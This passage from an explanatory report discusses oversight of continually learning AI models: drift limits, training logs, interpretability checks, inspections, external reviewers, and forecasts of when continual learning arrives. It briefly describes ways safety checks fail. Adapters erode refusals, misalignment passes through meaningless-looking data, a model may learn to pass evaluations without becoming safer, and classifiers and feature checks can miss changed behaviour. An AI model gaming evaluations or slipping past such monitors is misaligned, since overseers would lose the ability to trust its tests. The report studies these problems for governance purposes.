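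Choosing the threshold is hard because the size of a change doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The update that cut the coding assistant's use of os.path from 80% to 30% had a KL divergence of 0.58. Suppose another update cuts the assistant's refusal rate for dangerous requests from 98% to 96%. The assistant would comply twice as often, but the divergence would be only 0.008. A single limit loose enough to allow the useful coding update would also allow the refusal rate to fall sharply.

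The developer therefore needs a much tighter drift limit on safety prompts than on ordinary work. But the limit covers only the prompts in the set, and the Initiative acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory of how much drift is safe. Drift limits look more useful for cheaply flagging versions that need proper testing than for proving that a version can skip it.

### Recording what the model learned

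Update logs would record what data went into each version and how its behaviour changed. If the model caused harm, investigators could use the logs to look for the update responsible. Much of the engineering already exists, since Baseten's records for Trajectory link each answer to a version and a training run.

However, a log of the training data doesn't show what the model learned from it. In the experiment on number sequences, misalignment passed from one model to another through data that looked meaningless. The logs would also be large and sensitive. Cursor trains on billions of tokens per update, many of them from customers' code. A provider that promised to delete a customer's data would have to break that promise or leave a gap in the evidence. It could keep only summaries and digital fingerprints, but an investigator would learn less from them.

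### Keeping some parts of the model fixed

Another of the Initiative's proposals would divide a model into stable components for safety and changeable ones for learning, so that evaluators could examine the stable part thoroughly just once. A frozen base model with an adapter has a similar structure, but reviewing the base once doesn't guarantee safety, because the two parts produce each answer together. In the fine-tuning experiments, adapters weakened base models' refusals even though the base weights never changed.

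To truly separate safe behaviour from the rest of the model, the developer would need to know which components produce it and prevent everything else from overriding them. SafeAnchor tries to do this within ordinary training, and it slowed the decline in safety but didn't stop it. Stronger protection could block legitimate learning, for example when a hospital needs an assistant to discuss lethal drug doses more openly.

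Safeguards outside the weights are much easier to separate from model updates. Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users because they are the same model with different safeguards. A developer could update the model without changing its safeguards, but would have to check that they still work. A classifier that catches dangerous answers in the old model's style may miss the same content in the new model's style.

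### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests can cover only a sample of possible prompts. The Initiative suggests that developers could instead identify the internal features that produce refusals and check after each batch of training whether they still exist. A program could check 50 such features far faster than it could run thousands of tests. These checks might also detect damage before the model's answers changed.

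However, researchers' methods for finding these features assume a fixed model. After an update, the same feature might do something else, or a different one might do what it used to do. That happened in experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. The training that considerably changed the refusal pattern also produced the fewest harmful responses, so a check for the original pattern would have wrongly flagged the safest version.

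Developers already use such tools in a more limited way. According to cheema, the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from an investigator that examined each transcript with interpretability tools and a judge that scored the result. These tools can reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. But this method covers only selected conversations, while the Initiative has in mind a quick check of every update, and it needs revalidation when the model changes.

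### Continuous certification or regular inspections?

Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with permanent monitoring by a regulator, which could withdraw approval when the model's behaviour changed. Of the options, it would best suit a model that never stops learning. The Initiative points out that auditors would need continuing access to the training data, the weights and how updates change them. Few developers would welcome that, and each additional person with access to frontier weights makes theft easier.

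Constant testing could also make the tests less reliable, because if evaluators' conversations enter the training data, the model may learn to pass evaluations without becoming safer. The developer can exclude test accounts from training, but then it has to know which accounts they are. Evaluators could keep some accounts secret and make their requests look like ordinary traffic, but the model might then learn from a few of those requests.

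Patel's simpler proposal, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is that a government that wants safety evaluations should inspect model providers every month or quarter. Patel argues against concentrating on the moment before deployment because that moment will lose its meaning once models learn every day. Patel also thinks it is too early to lock in a regulatory system. With regular inspections, nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

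Scheduled inspections leave gaps, though. If an update causes a problem at a random time, quarterly inspectors will arrive about six weeks later on average, and monthly inspectors about two weeks later. A model updated every five hours goes through roughly 440 versions in a quarter. A developer that knew the inspection date could also deploy its best-behaved version beforehand, unless inspectors could choose saved checkpoints from earlier in the period.

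The larger objection is that review before deployment still matters for a new base model. Astra's hacking ability was a reason to add safeguards before release, and a quarterly visit could have come too late. Patel's own prediction makes this more pressing, because a company that learns mainly from deployment loses four months of experience by keeping a model internal for four months, so it will want to release its strongest models sooner. An outside check before release would counter that incentive.

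The most workable arrangement would be to reserve full reviews for new base models and large jumps in capability, test every routine update automatically, and have outsiders inspect the whole process every quarter. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a similar schedule, but the company writes them itself.

### Who can do the reviewing?

Developers have begun to give outsiders the kind of access that regular inspections would require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations to work inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure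 for resolving disputes.

Embedded assessors can watch a model change, unlike a tester who receives one checkpoint, but they can't examine every version. Six people each working 230 days a year would have less than one person-day for each of a model's 1,752 annual updates, and a serious test of dangerous capabilities takes much longer than that. Their time would be better spent checking the automated tests, choosing a few versions to study closely and investigating alarms.

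Finding enough suitable reviewers is another problem. Anthropic wants external reviewers with experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid, but it admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

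Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits important information. The policy uses the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* described as very high. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models. A heavily redacted report on models above the threshold would therefore need at least one external reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review of any Risk Report, though that review may stay private.

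AI systems will have to do much of the routine review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model can read far more logs than a person can, but one from the same developer may share the faults it is supposed to find. Using models from several companies would help if the developer is willing to give its competitors' models access to the evidence.

Private adapters raise a different problem, because the outside reviewer may have no right to see them. Microsoft's service, for example, lets only staff with access to the training data use the resulting model. The provider could send sealed tests that run inside the customer's systems and return only the scores. A hospital would then learn whether its adapter still refused dangerous requests, without showing the provider any patient records. Someone at the hospital would still have to judge whether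 the medical advice had become worse.

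## When do researchers and developers expect routine learning after release?

Forecasts for continual learning range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, partly because people mean different things by the phrase. Some mean a shared model whose weights change weekly or daily. Others mean an AI that learns a job over several months, as a new employee does, whether or not its weights change. None of the forecasts below gives a date for models with separate weights for each user.

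### Learning a job as a person does

The clearest forecasts use a test that Patel (2025) set in June. The test is whether an AI video editor, after six months of working for a podcast, would understand the host's preferences and the audience as well as a human editor would. Patel gave even odds that AI would meet this standard in any white-collar job by 2032, and expected developers to release a "broken early version" well before then.

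Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that a 50% chance by the end of 2028 seemed right. He expected AI to take over much of AI research first, so a method that might otherwise arrive in 2032 would come years sooner.

Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the same test on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Amodei guessed, with roughly even odds, that AI would pass it in one to three years, and was at least 95% confident that it would within ten. The AI editor he described would watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of edits and question the staff, then work from all that material in its context. His prediction could therefore come true without any update to the model's weights.

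In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that developers would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. As one reason, Patel described a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether dots on slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that a human assistant doesn't need one custom training run to learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. In the August 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still described continual learning as a future development and gave no date.

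### Predictions that someone will "solve" it

Others predict only that the problem will be solved, which makes their forecasts harder to check. In the summer of 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei gave a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two, so by early 2028. One of the methods he had in mind was simply a longer context window.

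Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from routine learning after release. He had also said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the shortcomings of AI agents, including their inability to learn in this way. The two statements are compatible because a simple idea can take a long time to get working. Patel counts two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the training method now looks straightforward.

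Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, doubted that Google's *Nested Learning* was one of those papers. He told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data and choose which parts of the model to update. A system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google did not test whether its model could pick up new skills in real settings, and the model had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the method would be enough.

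Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. But Sutton thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so his remark doesn't mean he expects today's chatbots to learn this way soon.

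EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript of a May investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls continual learning a major unsolved challenge and central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

In September, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle might leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might never generalise well beyond their training tasks, and that continual learning might be extremely hard. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely, so his answer is better evidence of what models still lack than of when they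 will gain it.

### Do the methods already exist?

Some researchers think developers could build a useful form of continual learning now but have prioritized other work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training itself. He thought nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use feature because other improvements were cheaper and models usually failed for other reasons.

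Kokotajlo's account of AI 2027 also starts with existing methods. The developer fine-tunes the model again every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. Kokotajlo called this solution "janky" and placed it in early 2027, with a more elegant one replacing it later that year.

Cursor's five-hour cycle is good evidence for this position, since Cursor put frequent shared updates into a real product about a year ahead of the scenario. But Composer gets quick, clear feedback on its edits, while Patel's video editor would get a few vague comments a week. Greenblatt concedes in reply that models learn less from each piece of feedback than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but treats both gaps as already narrowing.

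*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) lists other failures that remain unsolved at scale. One is that a model can learn a new fact without learning what follows from it. For example, a model that learns a company has moved from Paris to Lyon might still suggest meeting its staff for lunch in Paris. Both authors work for the venture capital firm a16z and want to encourage start-ups in the field, which makes their caution about deploying continual learning more persuasive.

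Weight updates also may not be necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in *Transformer*, thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts, more modestly, that saved notes and long context windows will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

### What had shipped by December 2026?

| Forecast | When made | Position in early December 2026 |
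|---|---|---|
| Douglas: solved in a satisfying way in 2026 | Late 2025 | Not met, with less than four weeks left |
| Patel: developers release something they call continual learning in 2026 | December 2025 | Met by smaller companies only |
| AI 2027: weekly, then daily, fine-tuning on real work from early 2027 | 2025 | Met early by one coding model, not by general assistants |
| Amodei: good chance of a solution in one to two years | February 2026 | Open until February 2028 |
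| Amodei: AI matches an experienced video editor in one to three years | February 2026 | Open until February 2029 |
| Kokotajlo: even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 | June 2025 | Open |
| Patel: even odds of human-like learning by 2032 | June 2025 | Open |

Douglas could claim partial success if notes and long contexts count as learning, but Patel, Millidge and Schulman all still treated the problem as unsolved late in the year.

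No frontier developer appears to have announced a product that keeps separate, continually updated weights for each user. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the closest product on sale, a service that lets customers train models of up to a trillion parameters on their own data. The service includes a recipe for continual learning based on self-distillation. In the company's example, the recipe raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at using tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% after ordinary supervised training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the company added its own 594-billion-parameter model to the service on 5 November. A business can therefore already have its own version of a very large model, but its engineers have to decide when to train it and on what data.

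Microsoft widened access to its tuning service in November, while OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Personal assistants still rely on text. According to a sponsor's message on the page for Patel's September episode, Patel's team uses Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceX's AI division, for something close to the video-editor test. The assistant works from a file of Patel's preferences to match Patel's notes to moments in a rough cut and suggest edits. The podcast still employs human editors.

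### Why companies want it

A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, losing almost nothing in the switch. Patel argues in the August essay that continual learning would end this. Changing providers would be like firing an employee who had spent months learning the business, so the provider could charge much higher margins. Business customers will recognize the lock-in, but they may have to accept it or give up a model that keeps improving.

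Patel also expects developers to pay for experience that their models can learn from. They might offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, or withhold their best models from customers who refuse. There may be room for large discounts. In a 2025 estimate cited by EconoTimes, DeepSeek said that leasing chips for a day's traffic cost $87,072, and that the traffic would have brought in $562,027 at the full price of its R1 model. At those figures, a provider could cut its price by 80% and still cover the cost of the chips, but not the cost of its researchers.

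The two incentives favour different kinds of updating. A private version of the model locks in the customer even if the provider never uses that customer's data for anything else. To learn from all its customers, the provider needs permission to pool their data, which a bank willing to pay for a private version may refuse.

How much a developer would gain from pooling is uncertain, and Patel has argued both sides. In the August essay, he predicts that the company with the best model will attract the most work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead, so he expects earlier releases. But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly. He also expected the returns to shrink, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work but the millionth would rarely see anything new.

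The evidence so far is closer to the December view. Cursor's live training improved its measures by 2% to 10%, a useful gain but not a large lead. If the returns shrink, a company with moderate traffic could catch up, and the pressure to release early would be weaker than Patel suggests.

### Why they might wait

Many business customers want a model that stays the same. A company selling to them has to keep pinned versions running even if it also offers a model that updates continually, and stricter release reviews add to the cost of each new version.

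Data restrictions limit what a shared model can learn. Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on customers' content, which helps it sell to security-conscious industries but rules out pooling that content to train a shared model. Aubakirova and Bornstein point out that private information is also harder to filter out of weights than out of retrieved text.

Some developers may not think they need continual learning. In February, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that existing methods could be enough to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He added that Claude Code's users rarely complain that it is unfamiliar with their code, since it can read the code when it starts. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already in the files. That seems right, and it means the companies earning the most from coding agents have the least commercial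 reason to hurry to develop continual learning. Amodei also told the journalist Ross Douthat that month that leaving continual learning out might be one way to make AI systems safe.

Frequent ordinary releases further reduce the need for live training. Anthropic released three models in ten weeks this autumn, and at that pace a correction that enters the next general release reaches users within a month or so. New base models also make personal adapters more expensive, because the provider has to retrain the adapters for each one. Retraining one person's adapter on a year of conversations costs about $8 at the rates used earlier. With about 16 base models a year, keeping it current would cost about $125 a year, more than half the price of a $20 monthly subscription. A provider could skip some releases, but customers with adapters would then be using an older model than everyone else.

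### Could AI researchers shorten the wait?

AI systems already do much of the work of developing new models. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, compared with none in February. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude was involved in about 90% of the work, often doing large parts of it under close direction. These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. In February, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier, and that he expected it to keep growing.

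That supports Kokotajlo's reason for expecting an earlier date. Patel found the argument implausible in December 2025, asking how a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the method that humans had failed to find. But an AI system doesn't need to learn on the job to test a thousand ways of reducing forgetting in a small model. Those experiments are well specified, need little compute and are easy to score, so they are the kind of research that AI should speed up most.

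Live trials with real users are harder to speed up than research. If the remaining work were two years of research followed by six months of trials, doubling the speed of research would cut the wait from 30 months to 18, but faster research alone could not bring it below six months.

Developers also have to decide how to use the extra research capacity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* imagines future versions of Claude continuously improved by Claude itself, and gives the date as "20XX?". That would be a very fast form of shared updating, but it need not involve learning from customers. The same AI researchers could produce better models every few weeks that don't learn after release, and users would then have less reason to care whether their current model had learned anything.
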